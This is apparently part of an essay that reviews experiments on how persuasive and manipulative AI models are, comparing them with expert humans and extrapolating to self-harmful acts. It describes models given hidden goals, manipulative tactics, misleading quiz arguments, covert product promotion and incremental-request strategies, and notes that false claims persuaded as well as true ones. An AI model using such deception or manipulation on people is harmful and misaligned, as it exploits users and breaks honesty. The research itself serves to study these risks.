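No published study has fitted a curve for persuasiveness to the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which compared models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 participants, in August and November of that year. The issues were a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The experiments measured the share of people who ended up on the AI's side, so the figures are not comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

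In the November experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. A Claude model had also ranked first in August, when the researchers tested the same Grok 4 but older models from the other three developers. The ranking stayed much the same from one generation to the next, which suggests that how each developer trains its models matters.

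General capability did not predict the persuasiveness ranking well. xAI reported that its Grok 4 model correctly answered 50.7% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. That was about twice the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, mainly because the models beat real campaign advertisements, which an older model had not done in a similar experiment. The August and November experiments offer another rough check, because the other models can be compared with Grok 4 in both. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points, and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9. OpenAI's model went from 1.0 point behind Grok 4 to 3.8 points ahead. All three changes are in the expected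 direction, but they are small enough to be partly chance. The experiments also differed, because in November the models always argued against the person's existing view, which they had not done in August.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect than moving to a new generation of models. GPT-5 raised support by 11.0 points when told to rely on facts and evidence, and by 20.4 points when told simply to persuade. The same change made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive. The advantage the earlier study found for using information may therefore depend on the model, and testing a model with only one set of instructions can badly underestimate what it can do.

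### Extrapolating the slope

The fitted slope gives a sense of how slowly a logarithm grows. Suppose someone wanted to raise the best measured average, 11.76 points, to 20 points by increasing training compute alone. The number of tenfold increases needed would be

(20 − 11.76) / 1.59 ≈ 5.2

which is roughly 150,000 times the compute. If training compute grew fourfold every year, this would take between eight and nine years.

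This calculation is not a forecast, because its slope is uncertain and it holds post-training fixed. The required increase in compute is about 7,400-fold at the top of the slope's interval and about 50-million-fold at the bottom. The change between the two versions of GPT-4o raised persuasiveness about as much as a 160-fold increase in compute would.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the AI model, its instructions, its training and the personal information it had. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. By May 2025, AI had therefore already moved people in that group by more than 20 points on average, without any increase in compute.

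The line could also overestimate how persuasive larger models will be. It has to flatten eventually because the scale stops at 100, and the smaller gains among the larger open models may be an early sign of this. People may also have psychological limits that no argument overcomes. Separately, compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability, because the figures count only initial training, while developers now put much of their effort into post-training and into letting models reason before they answer.

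### Compute and capability

A logarithmic curve looks like good news for the sceptics, since each further gain in persuasion costs ten times as much as the last. But the sceptics' claim is about capability, and compute is only a stand-in for it. Let A be the average shift, C the training compute and c the capability, and suppose that capability also rises with the logarithm of compute:

A = m + 1.59 log₁₀ C

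c = n + k log₁₀ C

Here m, n and k are constants. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

A = (m − 1.59n/k) + (1.59/k) c

This relationship is linear, so a given increase in capability adds the same amount of persuasion however capable the system already is. The diminishing returns in the first equation then come from converting compute into capability, and they would affect mathematics or programming just as much.

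The sceptics therefore still need measurements showing that persuasion improves more slowly than other abilities, and the available figures are difficult to compare. Chen and colleagues note that the best score on the easier tiers of FrontierMath rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025, far more than any measured gain in persuasion. But a 40-point rise on a mathematics test and a four-point shift in political opinion are measured in different units, and a test score rises faster when many of the questions are just beyond what earlier models could do.

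The slope also doesn't determine where a society-level system would be on the line. If such a system were equivalent to three more tenfold increases in compute, the line would predict an average shift of about 16.5 points, and if it were equivalent to ten, about 27.7. Neither number measures whether the system could get a well-informed person to do a self-harmful act.

### Average shifts and the chance of an act

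The shape of the curve also depends on the outcome scale. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest did not move. The difference may hardly matter for political advertising, but it is crucial for self-harmful acts, because in the second case a tenth of people would be extremely persuadable.

Even if persuasion shifts everyone's willingness to act by the same amount, its effect on behaviour depends on how far people are from acting. As an invented example, suppose willingness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and people act when theirs exceeds a threshold. The threshold is at the average for an ordinary act, such as signing a petition on an issue that divides people evenly, and 100 points above the average for a ruinous act.

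| Shift in everyone's willingness | People who do the ordinary act | People who do the ruinous act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.003% |
| 10 points | 66% | 0.016% |
| 20 points | 79% | 0.069% |
| 30 points | 88% | 0.26% |

Each further 10-point shift adds fewer signatures than the last, while the number of people who ruin themselves rises about fourfold or fivefold each time.

The last column offers some support to both sides. A persuader would have to move a typical person by 100 points to give them an even chance of doing the ruinous act, and at 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, no realistic amount of compute would be enough. But among 100 million people, a shift of 30 points would raise the number who do it from about 3,000 to about 256,000. The illustration assumes that willingness to ruin oneself moves as easily as an opinion about the minimum wage, which probably greatly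 overstates the persuader's effect.

### Which curve the data favour

An earlier section described three curves that would put the persuasion threshold very high. Measurements of persuasion on political opinions best fit steadily diminishing returns to compute. Persuasion kept rising as compute increased more than 10,000-fold, and each tenfold increase added roughly the same small amount.

These results give less support to the claim that persuasiveness has already levelled off. The 2024 study found signs of a ceiling for written messages, but models passed it when they held conversations, had better post-training or were given different instructions. There could still be a somewhat higher ceiling, and the flattening among the open models is weak evidence for one.

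Opinion surveys can hardly test the curve that stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply, because it describes the chance of an act that almost nobody surveyed would have done. In the invented example, a steady rise in willingness produced this curve for the ruinous act. The 2024 study contains a small real case of the same shape. Its weakest models had no effect on readers, and persuasiveness rose quickly once models could write legibly, stay on topic and argue for the correct side all at once.

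## AI compared with expert human persuaders

The scaling experiments mostly compared AI models with each other, so they don't settle how the models compare with skilled people. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for a low skill ceiling depends on that comparison. If trained humans are already close to the ceiling, AI should not be much more persuasive than they are.

In the most thorough test so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than every group of humans they recruited. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners.

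### Contests over political opinions

In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software then paired each listener at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. The pair typed in strict turns, usually for about 14 minutes, and the listener then rated their agreement again. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a human.

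The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information. The table shows how many points further the models moved listeners than each group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of an online survey panel | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
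| Elite debaters | World championship competitors, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after using a coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

AI moved listeners by about 14 points in the first two experiments, and the elite debaters had roughly two-thirds of that effect. The debaters could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

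The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had followed. They could also see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said at any stage. The tool narrowed the gap by only about half a point.

A group average can obscure a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. Three of the 318 estimates were nominally higher than the AI's at the usual significance level, while chance alone could have produced about 16. The human persuaders also differed very little from one another. The standard deviation between individuals was about 0.7 points across the groups, and the researchers detected no differences in skill among the elite debaters.

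The AI results show that if persuasion has a ceiling, it is at least 4 points above the level good human debaters reached. Someone who had seen only the human results could reasonably have concluded that the ceiling was low and that these debaters had reached it. AI Futures Project had warned against this kind of inference with its example of someone who has met only the people of one village.

### Donations to charity

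The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose canvassers had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Listeners talked for about ten minutes with one of 18 canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

People who talked to Claude gave 14.7 pence more than people who talked to a canvasser. Compared with the control conversation, Claude increased giving by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported a difference of 10.8 pence, and that figure still appears in many summaries.

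Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, but listeners also rated it above the canvassers on six other ways of encouraging people to give, including stirring their emotions and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. They found it more empathetic too. These ratings are some evidence that its advantage came from more than facts, but people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it highly.

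The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends to behaviour, at least when little is at stake. It is much weaker evidence about self-harmful acts, because participants could lose at most £1. Those who gave a children's charity part of a bonus they had just received would also probably still approve of the decision after calm reflection.

### Message length and speed

To find out why AI was outperforming elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models match the debaters' average message length of about 51 words and average delay of about 92 seconds.

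Getting the length right took some care, because language models follow word limits only loosely. Each day, the researchers gave a model a new target that would bring its overall average back to the debaters' by the end of the experiment. If L is the debaters' average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already completed, then

target = (L − pM) / (1 − p)

If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, for example, its next target would be 42.

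The slower models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and their checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between human and AI persuaders.

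Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. With the limits in place, ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much listeners had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only about half as much, and the AI seemed more human than it did without the limits.

The 89% figure describes group averages, so it does not show that the number of claims predicts how far a particular person's views move. The experiment also limited message length and speed together, which makes it hard to attribute the persuasion to the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may also give people less opportunity to question what they read.

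Giving someone 37 relevant facts is ordinary persuasion, but sending more than they can evaluate is closer to manipulation because it weakens their reasoning. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster. The AI's effects did not fade faster than the humans', which is mild evidence against the explanation that the AI succeeded by overwhelming people with facts.

If volume is the whole explanation, it cannot take a persuader much further in a short conversation. Tripling the number of claims went with a gain of 4.1 points. If every further tripling added the same amount, another 10 points would require

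37 × (37/12)^(10/4.1) ≈ 580 claims

As a rough illustration, a person reading 250 words a minute can read about 3,500 words in 14 minutes, which leaves six words per claim. A much more intelligent system would face the same limit because it could not make the person read faster. It would need better arguments or many more conversations.

### False claims

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the share of variation explained fell from 89% to 75%. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship), and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

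Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, offers a reassuring response to the study. Moody (2026) quotes him in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* as arguing that the AI's method "isn't some sinister magic" and that the success of facts is good news about human reasonableness. If persuasion requires evidence, reality ultimately limits what people can come to believe. This reassurance is weaker if listeners cannot tell true claims from false ones, because persuasion then requires only claims that sound like evidence.

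Stafford's argument is stronger when applied to the well-informed person in the sceptics' claim. Someone who knows what their house is worth and where they would live without it is hard to mislead about either. A persuader would have to make false claims about something that person could not easily check, such as a stranger's intentions.

### Listeners who knew the subject

AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points among people at the 75th, which suggests that knowledge gave listeners some protection. But these figures measure AI's lead, not its total effect, so the difference may be partly because humans did relatively better with knowledgeable listeners.

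The difference is in the direction the sceptics would expect, but knowing more about the two-child benefit cap than three-quarters of an online panel is very different from knowing every fact relevant to a decision about one's own life. The result shows that moderate knowledge does not cancel AI's advantage, but not whether full knowledge would.

AI's advantage over human experts was larger among listeners who agreed less with the policy at the start. Its lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. This is probably partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Still, the result suggests that ordinary political disagreement is a poor model for the resistance someone would feel to ruining themselves.

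Also, nobody told the listeners that they might be facing an AI, which the sceptics' well-informed person would know. The ideal listener described earlier would give little weight to 37 well-chosen facts if she knew that the persuader could search millions of statements for them, but these listeners had no particular reason to discount them.

### Effects after several months

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up survey. After five to ten months, AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects were no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and their earlier conversation with Claude had no detectable effect on how much they donated.

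An 85% loss of the persuasive effect supports the sceptics' case for slow acts, such as selling a house, but not for quick ones, such as a bank transfer. A persuader that people talk to every day could also renew the effect before it faded. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

### The case against the sceptics

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*, that AI "can decisively out-persuade humans", and filed the study under "Superpersuasion". If he is right, the results weaken several parts of the sceptics' case.

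First, the results contradict the idea that trained humans are near the limit of persuasion, at least for political opinions in text. The study did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about acts against people's own self-interest, but it removes a natural reason for believing it. If trained humans are not near the limit for changing opinions, sceptics need a separate argument that they are near it for persuading people to harm themselves.

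The order of events also counts against the view that persuasion requires disproportionately high capability. If it did, AI should have become persuasive late and only with special effort. Altman expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and for opinions he seems to have been right. The AI persuaders included GPT-4o, which was far from superhuman in general, and they were ordinary commercial models following simple instructions.

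### The case that the harder kind is still out of reach

However, the constrained models only tied with the coached debaters. Per word, AI has therefore reached the level of an excellent human, but the experiment provides no evidence that it has gone further. The unconstrained models led because they typed faster and had a huge store of facts. Those are real advantages, but they are different from the deep insight into a person that stories of irresistible machines usually involve.

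A well-informed person gains little from extra facts. Today's models can already write faster than anyone can read, so more speed would barely help a society-level system. It would have to say something better in 51 words than a debater does, and the study shows no superhuman skill at this to extrapolate from.

The size of the effect points the same way, since a lead of 4 or 5 points over elite debaters is hardly super-persuasion. In an October 2026 post on X, reproduced in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), Elon Musk wrote that many people, possibly including himself, would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", meaning that a single exchange would win them over. An average shift of 14 points after 14 minutes is far smaller than what Musk fears, and most of it disappears within months.

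The constrained test may understate AI's skill, though. Commercial models usually write at length, and the researchers had told these models to rely on information, which is difficult within a 51-word limit. A model trained to persuade in short messages might do better.

### Paid listeners and real audiences

The listeners had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers about policy issues. Tadepalli calls such conditions "easy-mode persuasion" and argues that the results have not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that money, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

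Election results are weak evidence here because a polling error can have many causes, and an advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections. Tadepalli's figures for chatbots that texted voters are more relevant. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about one in 600 to one in 300 of all the voters targeted.

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also sees attention as the main obstacle. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but far from revolutionary.

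These objections apply to a system that has to start conversations with strangers, but much less to an assistant that someone consults every day, which already has their attention and often their trust. Human persuaders also benefit when the listener already knows them, so the study may have underestimated them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage might not hold against persuaders the listener knows, such as a friend or a doctor.

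The experiment also put the humans at some disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of their messages but slowed them down, and speed seems to have decided the result. Humans might do better face to face, where they do not need to type, although earlier studies suggest that moving from text to video makes only a small difference to political persuasion.

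The study is strong evidence that AI persuasion in general isn't capped at human level, but weak evidence about how persuasive an AI must be to get people to harm themselves. It also suggests a way to detect progress towards this harder kind of persuasion, which is to test whether newer models can beat coached debaters while writing at the same length and speed. If they could, their advantage could no longer come from volume alone, and the sceptics would have more reason to worry than any current results give them.

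## From changed opinions to acts against one's own interest

Nearly all the experiments described so far measured opinions, and the one that measured donations could cost people at most £1. The sceptics' claim is about acts that would seriously harm the person who does them. Many kinds of act lie in between, and the table lists some of them in order of how much the person stands to lose.

| Act | Most that participants in AI persuasion experiments could really lose |
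|---|---|
| State an opinion | Nothing |
| Sign a petition | Some privacy, because they gave a name and email address |
| Give up part of a small bonus | About £4 |
| Choose a worse option when money depends on it | A payment for correct quiz answers |
| Hand over savings | No experiment with real savings |
| Harm one's own body | No experiment |

An act is self-harmful only if the person would regret it, however much they lose by it. Someone who gives £4 to a children's charity is £4 poorer but may be glad of it a year later, whereas someone talked into a wrong quiz answer loses very little but would take the answer back on learning the truth. Most experiments on behaviour have increased how much people give up without making the act something they would regret.

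### Signing petitions and giving money

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, instructed AI models to get British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs, and to hide that aim. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people who wanted to sign went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, included 14,779 people. Compared with a control group that talked to an AI about a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

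Requests that required more money or effort had smaller effects. In the first experiment, participants also received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and the AI raised the share they donated by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8 pence. People could then click up to 100 times to earn more money for the campaign, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 more times. That difference depended partly on a single petition, about child poverty. Among people with bonuses of £2 or £4, donations rose by 12 pence, about 4% of the average bonus. Within this narrow range, a larger bonus hardly reduced the extra share that people donated.

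The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, which is the study's most important result for the sceptics' claim. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with how far their opinions moved (0.87 and 0.85), but not with whether they signed. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for getting signatures.

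These correlations are very imprecise. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had similar effects on the number of signatures, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation to explain. The data therefore do not establish that opinions and actions are unrelated. They better support the narrower conclusion that supplying facts has no special advantage in getting people to act.

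That conclusion still weakens any inference from earlier results. The scaling curves measure changes in opinion, and AI's lead over elite debaters seems to have come from the number of claims it made. Neither result necessarily carries over to acts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that Claude raised more money than professional canvassers, so AI does have some advantage in getting people to act, but we can't infer the size of that advantage from the opinion studies.

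The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but it mostly won signatures from people who did. It got these supporters to do something they had not got round to doing. A self-harmful act normally has no such group of supporters. Few people, for example, already favour giving their house to a stranger. People who already wish to hurt themselves are a grave exception, discussed in the section on persuaders who choose their targets.

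### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation specifically, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. They ran one study on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (Britain, the United States and India).

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In finance they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two supplements. A third of them then talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. The rest read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and had the chance to act on it, first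 by signing a petition or seeing an adviser, for example, and then by committing some of their bonus.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome among people who talked to the AI with the odds among people who read the cards. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards. In finance, for example, 327 people who talked to the manipulative version switched to the fund it favoured and 175 did not, giving odds of 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, giving odds of 0.54 and a ratio of 3.44.

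In each cell below, the first figure is for the version with instructions to manipulate and the second is for the version with only a hidden goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched to the favoured side | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
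| Committed bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In policy and finance, the AI had a clearly larger effect on beliefs than on acts. In finance, the manipulative version got 65% of its opponents to switch funds, compared with 35% for the cards. But 62% of the people who talked to it staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In policy, 14.7% donated, compared with 12.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison between beliefs and acts is imperfect because the model argued for a particular fund, not for staking the bonus.

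In health, the AI barely outperformed the cards, and the version with only a hidden goal strengthened people's views less than the cards did. One reason may be that the health cards were unusually persuasive. They presented invented reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards presented analysts' views. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on finance, possibly because its safety training made it cautious.

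The gap between attitudes and actions appeared here too. Participants in India were more likely than those elsewhere to commit to policy and health actions, even though fewer of them ended up with a stronger belief.

Manipulative tactics added little. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, compared with 8.8% from the version given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were almost equally successful on policy. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better on some measures of belief, but its lead was not large enough to rule out chance on any measure of behaviour.

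Conversations were less likely to change minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear mainly when a conversation was already going badly. The counts are also uncertain because they were made by an AI judge, which matched human labels in only 57% of a set of difficult cases.

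None of this made participants worse off in any serious way. The funds, charities and supplements were fictitious, and the paper states that "there is no real-world harm". Even within the fiction, the choices were not clearly bad ones. Each pair of options involved a trade-off between risk and reward. A British participant who staked the £1 bonus could end up with £2, £1 or 50 pence. If u is the chance that the investment rises and d the chance that it falls, the average gain in pounds is

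u − 0.5d

Staking the money was therefore a good bet unless a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise. The AI had its clearest financial effect on a behaviour that was probably in people's interest, given what they knew.

### Choices that left people worse off

Participants did lose money in a quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers each and earned money for accuracy. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful input.

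| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points from that level, about twice the 7.8-point reduction caused by human persuaders. In a follow-up with partly different questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points.

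This is the closest any of these experiments came to a self-harmful act, since the loss was real and nobody would keep a wrong answer after seeing the right one. But the quiz takers were not well informed in the sense the claim requires, because they often did not know the answer and were not allowed to look it up. Even so, most of them resisted Claude's misleading arguments.

In theory, an ideal listener cannot expect to lose by listening, and real quiz takers came close to that standard. Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, which raised accuracy by 12.2 points, so its overall effect was

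(12.2 − 15.1) / 2 ≈ −1.5 points

A loss that small could easily be due to chance. For human persuaders the gains and losses cancelled exactly, and for DeepSeek the overall loss was about 4.6 points. These averages understate the danger from a manipulator that lies only about the decision that matters.

Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. The gap narrowed by about one point per question, to about four by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers.

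Liu and colleagues measured how often quiz takers followed a persuader before and after a question on which it argued for the wrong answer and they stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. They followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such a question and 60.5% afterwards, while the rate for human persuaders barely changed. The likelier explanation is that people learned to discount Claude. If the drop had occurred only because knowledgeable people catch a persuader more often and follow it less, human persuaders would have seen a similar drop.

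AI can steer people much further when they care little about a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly labelled a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular readers choose a book to keep. Of those using a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

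The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. Participants also had little attachment to their choice. When the researchers offered $1 instead of the book, 61% to 70% of each group took the dollar. A threefold effect on a choice worth less than a dollar to most participants is weak evidence about choices that matter to them.

Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, which came unusually close to testing what people would want if fully informed. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. A few people evidently regretted what the chatbot had led them to choose, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

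Other researchers have tested harmful choices, but only in hypothetical scenarios. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025), 233 people considered imaginary financial and emotional problems, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. After talking to a manipulative AI, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones. With a neutral AI, they switched in roughly a third of financial cases (the paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8%) and 12.8% of emotional ones. Giving the manipulative AI a list of established psychological tactics did not make people switch more often.

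People were therefore harder to persuade on emotional problems, where they may have relied more on their own judgement. But they did not have to live with the solutions they chose, so they had less reason than usual to check the advice.

### Romance scams

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a test of whether AI could gain people's trust the way romance fraudsters do. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human.

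The sample is very small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training. The volunteers also did not know that one partner was an AI, so the experiment does not test how a well-informed person would respond. It does suggest that an AI can get people to comply with a small request after a week of friendly conversation, though neither partner asked for money.

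Fraud operations provide some evidence about larger requests. The same researchers collected accounts from 145 people inside such operations. About 87% of the workforce handled the early conversations, while a few senior specialists handled the stage when victims hand over large sums. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using AI in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. None of the accounts described an operation that AI ran from start to finish.

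People with a strong financial interest in getting this right were therefore still leaving the request that would cost victims the most to skilled humans. This favours the sceptics only modestly. The specialists also run fake trading platforms and launder money, so their job is not purely persuasion. Insiders said the main obstacle to wider automation was cost, because the forced labour of trafficked people was cheaper than AI. The interviews also predate the models of late 2026.

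### Why experiments stop at small losses

Researchers may not seriously harm participants to test whether people can be persuaded to harm themselves. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in human experiments is indefensible, and cite the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of American research ethics. The ethics board approved the romance experiment on the condition that its risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging.

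To protect participants, Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress, and the romance researchers screened out people in severe distress. The published averages therefore leave out some of the people a manipulator could most easily harm.

Ethics approval also makes the results harder to interpret, because participants have good reason to feel safe, as did the students in Sydney who reached into acid. If a participant in a university study signed over a large sum to a chatbot, they might be assuming that the university would give it back.

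Studies with larger sums have had other limitations. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants had to guard $100 from an AI that tried to persuade them to give it up, but they knew the money was imaginary. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used real money. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity if they won it, some after talking to ChatGPT and some after talking to another person. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions. That might be because more money was at stake than in the donation experiments, or because the advisers were helping people decide rather than trying to persuade them.

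Researchers could run a somewhat more demanding test by giving people a few hundred pounds and having an AI try to persuade them to give it up, although people probably part more easily with money they received an hour ago than with savings. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to study higher-stakes situations ethically, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Even if an AI succeeded in a test of that kind, the result would be far from showing that it could persuade someone to give up their home.

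### Extrapolating to ruinous acts

If resistance rises smoothly with cost, the measured effects imply that today's AI would very rarely succeed with ruinous requests. Let p be the chance that a person does the act without the AI's influence and r the odds ratio for the AI. The chance with the AI is then

p′ = rp / (1 − p + rp)

Suppose one person in 10,000 (an invented figure) would hand their savings to a stranger after reading a one-sided case for doing so. The largest odds ratio in the DeepMind study, 4.76, would raise that to about one in 2,100. The ratio for committing bonus money, 1.52, would raise it to about one in 6,600. An even chance of success would require a ratio of 9,999.

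Nobody knows whether the ratio stays constant as the stakes rise. The petition and DeepMind experiments both found weaker effects on giving money than on some outcomes that required less of participants, but the sums were only a few pounds. Resistance could also rise sharply at some point. People may give away £2 without much thought but sleep on a decision about £2,000 and ask their family about £200,000. If so, the small-stakes results would underestimate people's resistance to larger requests.

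The opposite error is also possible, because a persuader does not have to ask for everything at once. Suppose it splits the loss of someone's savings into twenty requests, each only slightly larger than the last, and the person agrees to each with a probability of 90%. The chance that they agree to all twenty is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

This is about 1,200 times the invented one-in-10,000 chance for a single request. The calculation assumes that people compare each request with the previous one and never consider the total. If agreeing made them more suspicious, they would be less likely to agree to each further request, and the advantage over a single request could disappear.

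The petition study tested a short version of this approach, in which the model led people from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit pledge. This raised signing by 20.6 points, about as much as helping people make a concrete plan (21.2) and slightly less than letting the model combine every strategy (23.7). Building up commitments therefore worked no better than these alternatives within one short conversation, though people had little to be wary of when the final step was only a signature.

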